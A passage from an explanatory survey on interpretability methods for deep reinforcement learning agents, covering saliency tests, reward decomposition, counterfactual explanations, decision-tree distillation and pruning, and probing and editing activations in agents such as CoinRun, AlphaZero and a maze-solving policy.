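More recent work builds the behavioural check into the method. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency on each object, average it over 50 fixed inputs and track it during training. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency of trained DQN agents fell on the bricks, against about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. This suggested that new brick colours would harm the DQN agents most. When they recoloured the bricks, the DQN agents lost almost all of their reward and the others were barely affected. Changing the points display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

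Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with a second ball. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, it usually went for the one with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Three other saliency methods reproduced the main patterns. This is stronger evidence than a single suggestive frame, because the maps led to predictions that could have failed. But the results concern average reliance on objects that the researchers chose in advance, and don't explain individual actions. The researchers also state that saliency profiles alone cannot establish what a policy uses.

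All the maps so far measure an immediate change in output, so they can miss the delayed consequences that make controllers hard to explain. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) instead reran the whole episode. They studied a robot policy that receives camera images, readings of the arm's own position and a written instruction. They split a successful run into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase, for example with an average image or an empty instruction, and let the robot continue from the resulting state. Each input's score is its Shapley value for final success, estimated from 128 random orderings.

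Across 30 simulated tasks, this approach identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in action. In 25 tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases. Inputs could also substitute for each other: among pairs that seemed to overlap, the later input's contribution rose about 3.3-fold when the earlier one was missing. Sometimes the robot completed the task without returning to its original path, so a large change in movement did not always mean that the missing input was essential. The approach can show that the camera mattered during a phase, but not which object in the picture did.

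None of these tests compares a map with a complete, independently known account of how the agent works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) aim to provide such a standard in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that computes gradients, and it exactly reproduced the memory and screens of a reference version on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index. A gradient map would therefore suggest that the joystick has no effect. A smoothed calculation correctly highlighted the cannon's moving edges. So far, Maier and colleagues have explained only the console's behavior, and have not yet used the software to rank saliency methods or applied it to a trained agent.

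## Can an action be explained by its alternatives?

A saliency map highlights parts of the screen, but someone watching an agent often asks why it went left rather than right. The answer has to include the action the agent did not take. It can compare what the agent expects from each action, show a situation in which the agent would have gone right, or simulate what would have happened if it had.

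### Splitting a Q-value into kinds of reward

Q-values of 4 for left and 2 for right show which action the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits each Q-value by the kind of reward behind it. The designer sorts the rewards into kinds, such as coins and damage, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind *c*. It then takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

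| Action | Coins | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In this invented example, going left has an advantage of 3 on coins and a disadvantage of 1 on damage, for a net advantage of 2. The agent went left because it expects the extra coins to outweigh the damage.

The split is exact because a return is a sum of rewards, so we can add up coins and damage separately. Each part satisfies its own Bellman equation, Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)], where *a′* is the action that the whole policy takes next. The coin value therefore measures the coin reward expected if the agent goes on to follow that policy, rather than one that pursues only coins.

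The parts describe expected outcomes, and the agent adds them up to choose an action, so the explanation is faithful about that step. But it doesn't show how the network computes each part. One network might output 5 because it has found coins in the image, and another because it recognizes a wall that always stood near coins in training. The designer also has to build the split into the agent before training.

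Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used six kinds of reward for an agent that had to attack one of four areas of a map at each decision. The agent's values included large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. The algorithm had learned the values of a policy that still explored, sometimes by attacking friendly units at random, and the expected penalties remained after training, when exploration stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia, and the total Q-values alone would not have shown it.

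Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, produce a similar breakdown without changing the agent. They train extra networks called influence predictors alongside it, one for each source of reward:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures how strongly a source can affect the agent from its present position. The maximum is over the next action *a′*, as if the agent would head straight for the source. These values don't add up to the agent's Q-value, and the agent doesn't use them. In a grid world, the combined predictors favoured the agent's action in 72% of cases, or 76% when a trained classifier combined them. In the remaining cases, an explanation based on the predictors may describe a preference that the agent doesn't have.

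### Tracing how an action leads to a goal

Reward bars show that an action should bring coins but not how. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds the steps in between with an action influence model, a graph whose nodes are quantities in the environment and whose arrows run from cause to effect. Each arrow is labelled with an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A regression model learns the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

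To answer "Why not build barracks?", the method compares the chains for the actual and alternative actions and reports where they differ. In one example, the agent has one supply depot, but the model calculates that three would be best. The method answers that the agent built a depot to have more of them, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

A person must draw this graph by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows from data, but someone must still specify in advance which variables make up the environment. A deeper problem is that the equations describe the environment, not the policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the method, acknowledges that such explanations can justify an action without showing what led the agent to pick it. An agent that builds depots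 out of habit would get the same explanation. The extension therefore takes its reasons from a small decision tree that imitates the agent. Its explanations also include a later action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking after training soldiers.

### Changing the scene until the action changes

A counterfactual state is an altered scene *s′* in which the policy picks the other action, so that π(s′) = a′. The change should be as small as possible. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill. On the altered screen, a ghost is gone and he takes the shortest path. This suggests the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not simply missed the shorter path.

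To make such screens, they sort recorded screens by the action that the agent chose on each. They then train an image generator *G* to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as similar programs turn pictures of horses into zebras. Training penalizes images that don't look like the game and images that a second network doesn't match to the desired action. It also penalizes unnecessary changes by translating each screen to the new action and back, and comparing the result with the original:

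‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The second network only approximates the agent, so an altered screen may not make the agent itself choose the intended action. When Huber and colleagues tested the screens on five agents, the agents chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so this is much better than chance. But when an agent does not choose the intended action, the explanation is false. Running the policy on each altered screen would reveal these failures before anyone sees the explanations.

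A small change to the image may also be difficult or impossible to bring about in the game. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore looks for counterfactual states that the agent can reach by acting. In the paper's grid world, the agent can shoot a dragon from the same row or column if nothing is in the way. Deleting a tree from the image is a small change, but in the game the agent has to walk to the tree and chop it down, and trees can grow back.

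RACCER searches possible futures and gives each path a score with three parts. *R* is the length of the path, scaled between 0 and 1. *F* is 1 minus the probability that the policy would take the steps in the path, and *S* is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the desired action at the end. Lower values are better. If the policy would take the two steps of a path with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, *F* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the agent then chooses the desired action in 9 of 10 simulated runs, *S* is 0.1.

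In the dragon world, every state that RACCER found was possible and led to the desired action, but it found a state for only 75% of requests. Most of its failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but only 76% of its states obeyed the rules of the game and 58% led to the desired action. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that it did poorly in part because its design suits images rather than small grids.

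Reachability matters most to people who want to act on an explanation, since a screen that could never occur in the game can still give accurate information about the network. A path of several moves may change several things without showing which of them mattered. RACCER is therefore better at showing what would have to happen for the agent to shoot than at isolating what stopped it from shooting now. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

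### Playing out the other action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a program that shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It makes a simulated car take its second-best action once, then lets the policy drive for seven more steps. A video shows this alternative future alongside the real one. The two can look almost identical because the car may steer back. *TalkToAgent* (2025) avoids this by maintaining the alternative action for a chosen period, and it can also compare how much of each kind of reward the two futures bring.

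COViz needs a simulator it can rewind. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) instead uses a learned world model and adds a second model that runs backwards in time. Its agent is a version of DreamerV3 that makes coffee in a simple two-dimensional game.

Suppose the agent walks past a cup that a viewer expected it to pick up. The forward world model takes the current state and the action "pick up" and predicts the next state, in which the agent has the cup. This shows what picking up the cup would have led to, but not why the agent didn't do it. The reverse world model takes that predicted state and the same action, and predicts what the state before it should have been. The decoded image might show the cup on the counter, where the agent always found it in training. The viewer can compare this image with the actual kitchen and see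 that somebody has moved the cup.

To train the reverse model, Singh and colleagues feed it recorded sequences in reverse order. The model does not consult the policy when it makes a prediction. Bayes' rule shows what it learns from the recordings:

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) × d(s)

Here *d(s)* is how often state *s* appears in the recordings, and π is the policy that produced them. The policy's preferences therefore affect the prediction only through past behaviour. The model tends to imagine states in which the agent used to take the action, but the current agent might not take it there. Giving the imagined state to the actor would test this.

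### Do these explanations help people?

Several experiments have compared people who saw such explanations with people who saw none or a different kind. The table gives the number of people whose answers the researchers analysed.

| Explanation | People | Task | Result | Satisfaction and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | 120 | Predict the next action in StarCraft II | 10.9 points out of 16, against 8.5 with no explanation | More satisfying than a simpler explanation; no significant gain in trust |
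| Influence predictors | 81 | Predict the agent's route twice | 86% right both times, against 55% with no explanation | More satisfying than a heat map; no clear gain in trust |
| RACCER | 121 | Predict the next action in the dragon world | 76% correct, against 71% with GANterfactual-RL | Rated more useful and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy |
| GANterfactual-RL | 81 | Name the object that matters most to each of three agents | 1.65 correct out of 3, against 0.8 with no explanation | No gain in satisfaction |
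| COViz with reward bars | 115 | Judge which rewards a driving agent values more | 64% correct, against 31% with only clips of the agent | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Reverse world model | 70 | Identify what changed in the kitchen | 65% correct, against 27% with no explanation | Both higher |

Better predictions did not reliably come with more satisfaction or trust. The RACCER study had no group without explanations, so it shows only that one kind worked better than another. RACCER's users were no better at choosing the right agent for a given aim, such as finishing quickly. GANterfactual-RL helped people understand what different agents pursued, but it did not help them choose between the agents. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing which strategy works best in the game.

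Anderson and colleagues tested whether people could both predict an agent's actions and describe how it chose them. They assigned 124 students with no background in AI to four treatments: no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars, or both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which area the agent would attack and then saw the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. Only the students who saw both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than those with no explanation. The eight students who noticed the agent's paranoia had all seen the bars.

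Their predictions did not improve consistently. At three of the decisions, the students with both maps and bars were the least accurate, and those with no explanation were the most accurate. Some said there was too much information to take in. At another decision, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. The agent's choice depended on its own health, and the bars did not show how much attention it paid to that.

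Amitai and colleagues ran two studies with three driving agents that placed different values on speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the first study, they recruited 147 people and showed each of them one kind of explanation. The combination of COViz videos and reward bars was clearly better than videos alone, which led to 42% correct answers, or bars alone, which led to 45%. In the second study, they showed each person all three kinds and analysed 49 of the 50 people recruited. The scores were similar, at 40% for videos, 48% for bars and 63% for the combination. Practice may have helped the combination because it always came last, but this doesn't apply to the first study. Although the combination scored highest, 53% ranked it as their least favourite, and 57% preferred the videos alone.

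*Distal Explanations* reports a study of 90 people in which the largest gain came in a task where they had to help the agent and were asked what they themselves would do next. With the extended explanations, 81% of their choices were right, compared with 50% for action influence models. In the two scenarios where people instead predicted the agent's action, the extended explanations were not significantly better than action influence models.

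The largest gain in the table comes from the study by Singh and colleagues. All 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee properly in four altered kitchens. They then picked an object and a change to it from lists with 16 possible combinations. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw the imagined states next to snapshots of the real ones. They reported a lower mental workload than the other 33 and took about as long.

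This is good evidence that the pictures help people identify what has changed. But Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed kitchen so that it would fail when they changed something. A model trained on only one layout will tend to draw that layout, so the picture may come close to showing participants the answer. The participants did not have to predict what the agent would do in a new kitchen. The explanation group also reported more trust, but every video showed the agent struggling with its task, so the higher ratings don't show that people had learned when to rely on it.

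### When the imagined outcome is wrong

An explanation based on predicted outcomes can mislead when the model's predictions are wrong. Suppose the agent in the coins example expects a reward of 5 from the coins on the left but gets only 1. After the damage of −1, going left is worth 0, so going right would have been better, at 2. "It went left for the coins" correctly reports what the agent expected, but would mislead anyone who wants to know what going left actually brings.

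How much such an error matters to the explanation depends on how the agent chooses actions. MuZero and TD-MPC2 search through predicted outcomes, so a wrong prediction can be the real reason for an action. DreamerV3's actor doesn't look ahead, so a rollout generated afterwards may show what the actor learned from, but it wasn't part of the decision. A simulator like the one behind COViz avoids prediction errors, but it shows what would really have happened, which may differ from what the agent expected.

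The effects of rejected actions are especially hard for a learned model to predict, because an agent that rarely takes an action collects little data about it. Singh and colleagues warn that their reverse model may do badly on states far from those the agent usually visited in training. They add that world models tend to forget parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. Errors can also build up over a long rollout.

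Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025), in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, use such errors to diagnose failures. They compare the states, actions, rewards and values that a Dreamer agent's world model predicts with those in the observed run, step by step. This can show whether the world model predicted coins that weren't there, or whether it correctly predicted an empty corridor but the value estimate was too high. An ordinary run contains only the actions the agent took, so checking the model's prediction for a rejected action requires trying that action in the environment.

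## Can a neural policy be replaced by a readable program?

The methods so far explain individual decisions and leave the network in place. Another approach trains a simpler policy, called a surrogate policy, to imitate the whole neural policy. The surrogate is a program that people can read, often a decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no tests on the observation where each answer leads to another test or to an action. A surrogate can be used to explain the network or to replace it.

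### Copying a network into a tree

In a standard test task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. The observation consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed at which the pole rotates. A small tree for this task might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

```
if the pole rotates right faster than 0.3:       push right
else if the pole rotates left faster than 0.3:   push left
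else if the pole leans right:                    push right
else:                                            push left
```

This tree has three test nodes and four action nodes. If the pole leans slightly left but rotates right at 0.5, the tree pushes right, and a reader can see that rotation took priority over the lean. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found that a tree with one test and two actions was enough to get full reward in a version of this task.

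Fitting such a tree to records of the network's observations and actions often fails, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. After the tree makes one mistake, the pole may tilt further than the network ever let it, and the records contain no example of what to do. A tree that errs with probability ε in the network's usual states can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, that is up to 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

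Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing examples:

1. Run the network and record each state and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree control the cart, and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute which action the network would have chosen in each of those states.
5. Add these examples to the records, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the tree that does best in separate tests. The reward lost by using the tree instead of the network then grows roughly as uTε, where *u* is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over afterwards. *u* is small if the network can recover within a few steps, but if one mistake drops the pole for good, *u* can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

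### Weighting the costly mistakes

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, however much reward they lose. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a large reward behind a hatch near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The network goes left and takes the hatch. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the hatch but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

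Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight to each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's value for the state, and the minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the value lost by taking the worst action. Suppose pushing right and left have Q-values of 95 and 94 when the pole is nearly upright, and 90 and 10 when it is about to fall. The weights are 1 and 80, so VIPER picks the second state 80 times as often when it draws examples for fitting the tree. If the network provides action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

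In Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. This advantage may depend on the setting. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues used a different version of Pong and found that trees of equal size did about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. Their trees could also compare two quantities in one test, which may have made the weights less useful. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

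### Explaining the network or replacing it

Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, turns the tree into a Python program that people can edit. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. In the Pong program, one of the six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle rather than the ball's. The two heights were 99.9% correlated, so this flaw, which resembles goal misgeneralisation, didn't show in ordinary play. Performance dropped in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in the program prevented the drop without retraining.

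The program's reliance on the opponent does not prove that the network relied on it too. When two quantities are almost identical in the records, the fitting algorithm may pick either one, regardless of which one the network uses. Running the network itself against the motionless opponent would be a better test.

A tree can also fail where the network succeeds. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in ordinary tests. They then used a solver, a program that searches for any situation that violates a stated rule, and found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case.

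Researchers usually measure how well a program matches a network by the share of visited states in which both choose the same action. At 98% agreement, they still differ on about 20 actions in a run of 1,000 steps, and the figure does not show whether those differences matter. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compares agreement with return in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. For one DQN network, a decision tree agreed in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the paper's networks always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the agreement was uninformative.

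Policies that earn equal reward can also behave differently. In a pole-balancing experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a tree at most seven tests deep kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, as did the network. But the network varied its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, which could wear out a real machine.

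Even a decision tree that chose the same action as the network in every state would match only the network's behaviour, so the tree's tests might not correspond to anything inside the network.

These objections are much weaker if the tree replaces the network. The tests on the path through the tree then produce the action, so reporting them is a faithful explanation, and the tree only has to do the job well. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in the problem cases. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game, though this proof doesn't apply to the network.

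Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to extend safety results from decision trees to the original networks. They distilled policies for groups of simulated drones into trees with 97.9% agreement. Using a model checker, which computes the probability of events such as collisions, they found a collision probability of 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. When they simulated the original networks, the safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. The simulation is good evidence about the networks under the tested conditions, but it isn't a proof.

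### When is a tree too large to read?

Each of the drone trees had about 1,800 tests. A computer can check a tree this size, but nobody can understand all of it at once. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to get close to the network's reward. A single decision may still be easy to follow, because a tree 15 levels deep uses at most 15 tests to choose an action.

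Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure both kinds of readability without human raters. They use the time a program takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison. Without this step, library functions hide these operations, and policies of very different sizes get almost the same score.

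One study distilled about 40,000 policies of four types: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that can compare two quantities in one test, and small neural networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. Trees were more readable than small networks when readability was measured by computing time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree when it was measured by size. The size result fits earlier arguments that a compact network may be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

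More readable policies did not always get less reward. In Lunar Lander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without reducing the reward, and the best compromise was a small neural network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the least readable policies failed to solve the game. No distilled policy solved Seaquest, whose observation has 180 values. The number of values in the observation was the best predictor of how readable a successful policy could be. On the robot tasks and Atari games, the distilled policies on average performed much worse than the original networks.

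Both measures are only proxies for human understanding. The rankings by computing time agree with user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations, but neither measure tests whether a reader knows what the variables mean.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with large distilled trees and shrink them by pruning. The trees have up to 1,024 leaves, the nodes that give an action. The table shows average rewards before pruning for five of their ten tasks.

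| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They compared three ways of pruning. One cuts the tree at a fixed depth, and another replaces a test with an action if nearly all the examples that reach the test have that action. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, removes the least-used nodes and measures the reward again. If the reward falls too far, this method restores the nodes and tries smaller groups. All three methods also remove any test whose two answers lead to the same action.

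The pole-balancing tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32, so a smaller tree sometimes earned a higher reward. But a rarely used branch may handle an emergency, and the reward check can prevent its removal only if the emergency occurs in the test runs. Ringer and Tokic also note that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one.

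*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a distilled policy performs poorly when the network's behaviour doesn't fit a small tree. This is an argument for training the tree directly with reinforcement learning.

### What if the input is an image?

Most of the Atari results above use trees that receive a list of objects and their coordinates, because a reader would learn little from a test such as "is pixel 3,120 brighter than 0.4?" Bastani and colleagues used such trees even though the network they copied received images.

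Qian and colleagues instead used a neural network to compress each screen into 16 numbers and fitted decision trees to those numbers. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow these steps without learning what the agent responded to. Similar rules are much easier to interpret in Lunar Lander, where the inputs are quantities such as speed and angle.

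*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models trained on images and text to help build an extractor of meaningful features, then trains a tree on those features by reinforcement learning. The feature names make the tree readable, but the extractor still has to find the right things in the image. A list of objects can also omit something essential; Kohler and colleagues give the examples of the oxygen level in Seaquest and the walls in Ms. Pac-Man. In the drone experiments, trees using raw observations reached only 78.2% agreement, and Farooq and Iqbal had to design 50 candidate features to do better.

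### Putting a tree into words

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a distilled tree and a language model to explain a policy's actions in ordinary language. They fit the tree with DAgger, extract the tests that lead to the current action, and have the language model write an explanation from those tests, a description of the task and a few examples.

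One test used a simulated rescue mission in which an agent might search all the rooms first or clear rubble as soon as it found some. In some situations, both strategies call for the same next step. When the agent was searching in such situations, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of its explanations if it was given the path through the decision tree. When it was given recorded states and actions instead, it was never right, because it assumed that the agent would clear rubble. Each figure comes from 20 examples. The path was less useful for predicting what the agent would do after reaching an immediate goal, since it covers only the current decision.

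In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were about four times as high with the path-based explanations as with none. They were about 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded states and actions, which seem to have misled people. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation and could not reliably detect false statements in them.

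The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues had a known answer to check against. Such rules may be easier for a tree to copy than a neural policy. With a neural policy, the tree may copy the network inaccurately, and the language model may also describe the tree incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that it only needs to be accurate enough to be useful. That may be all someone needs if they only want to predict a robot's next move.

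## What do the activations inside a policy network represent?

Researchers study a policy network's activations to learn how it chooses actions, which a readable copy of the policy doesn't show. They use probes to find out what information the activations represent, and intervene on the activations to test which of that information the network uses.

### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent that plays the original version of CoinRun. The agent has no memory and sees one small image at a time. Its network has five convolutional layers, each of which outputs several channels. A channel is a grid of activations made by applying the same filter across the image, so one channel can respond to coins wherever they appear.

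Hilton and colleagues measured how much each activation in the third layer contributes to the value estimate. They scaled the layer's activations *a* up from zero to their actual values and averaged the sensitivity of the value estimate *F* along the way:

contribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

These contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then grouped the channels into a few directions, which are weighted combinations of channels, and looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. The directions also explained some errors. In one frame, the estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin direction.

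To test whether the network uses these directions, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights so that the next layer no longer received one of them. The table shows how many of 10,000 levels each obstacle ended after this edit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
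| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended obstacle, which is good evidence that the agent uses these directions to avoid it. But the agent hit far more buzzsaws when they were invisible than when it lacked the buzzsaw direction, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

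Finding a coin detector in the network does not show that the agent's goal is to get coins. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by two points there, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations like this explain why some features' contributions to the value estimate had an unexpected sign.

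Hilton and colleagues also found that features were easier to interpret in agents with more varied training. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at, so Hilton and colleagues still call the link between varied training and interpretability highly unproven.

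### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with tree search, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined whether the network represents human chess concepts anyway. They took concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins.

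For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer at many stages of training. A probe predicts the concept's value *c* from a layer's 16,384 activations *z* by minimizing

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The second term pushes most of the weights *w* to zero, so the probe relies on a few activations. The researchers used 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 others for testing. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers.

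Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the board. The probe for Stockfish's overall score reached an R² above 0.75 after ten layers. For many concepts, accuracy began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time the network's opening moves were also changing quickly. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that it looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Researchers have since studied whether other chess networks look further ahead, and whether agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban form plans.

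A sparse linear probe may score imperfectly because the network lacks the concept or stores it in a form the probe cannot read. Some errors also reflected real differences between the network and Stockfish. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's position score can leave out such captures because its search handles them.

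McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe would get the same score if the network represented only something that accompanies the concept. Testing for this by changing the board is hard because changing one chess concept can also change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attacker, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

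*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for concepts in AlphaZero without starting from a human-made list. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI agent, then used puzzles to test whether four top grandmasters could understand and apply them. This tests whether a concept contains useful chess knowledge, not whether AlphaZero's own moves depend on it.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

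*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network of one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. In new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Only the walking distance to the cheese matters for the best route, but the straight-line distance helped predict the agent's behavior even after accounting for the walking distance. The agent therefore seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close.

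A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found that high activations in 11 of the channels followed it.

They then copied these 11 channels from one maze into another. This changed the agent's preferred action at the decision point in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly affect the decision through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information, because otherwise copying them between mazes with the cheese in the same place would change nothing. In a broader test over every square of 30 mazes, the average change in action probabilities was much smaller, at 0.88% for the same location and 1.26% for a random one. Copying 11 randomly chosen channels instead changed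 the probabilities by an average of 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively.

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels directly. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position matching a place they had chosen. The agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese, although this was one of 32,768 activations in the layer. To measure how well such edits work, they used the probabilities of the *t* steps on the direct route to the target:

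score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

If the agent takes three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, it follows the whole route with probability 0.216, and the score is the cube root of this, 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These scores are per-step averages, not success rates. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means that the agent follows the direct path without a wrong step only about 1.3% of the time, though it may still reach the target after a detour.

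Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to target.

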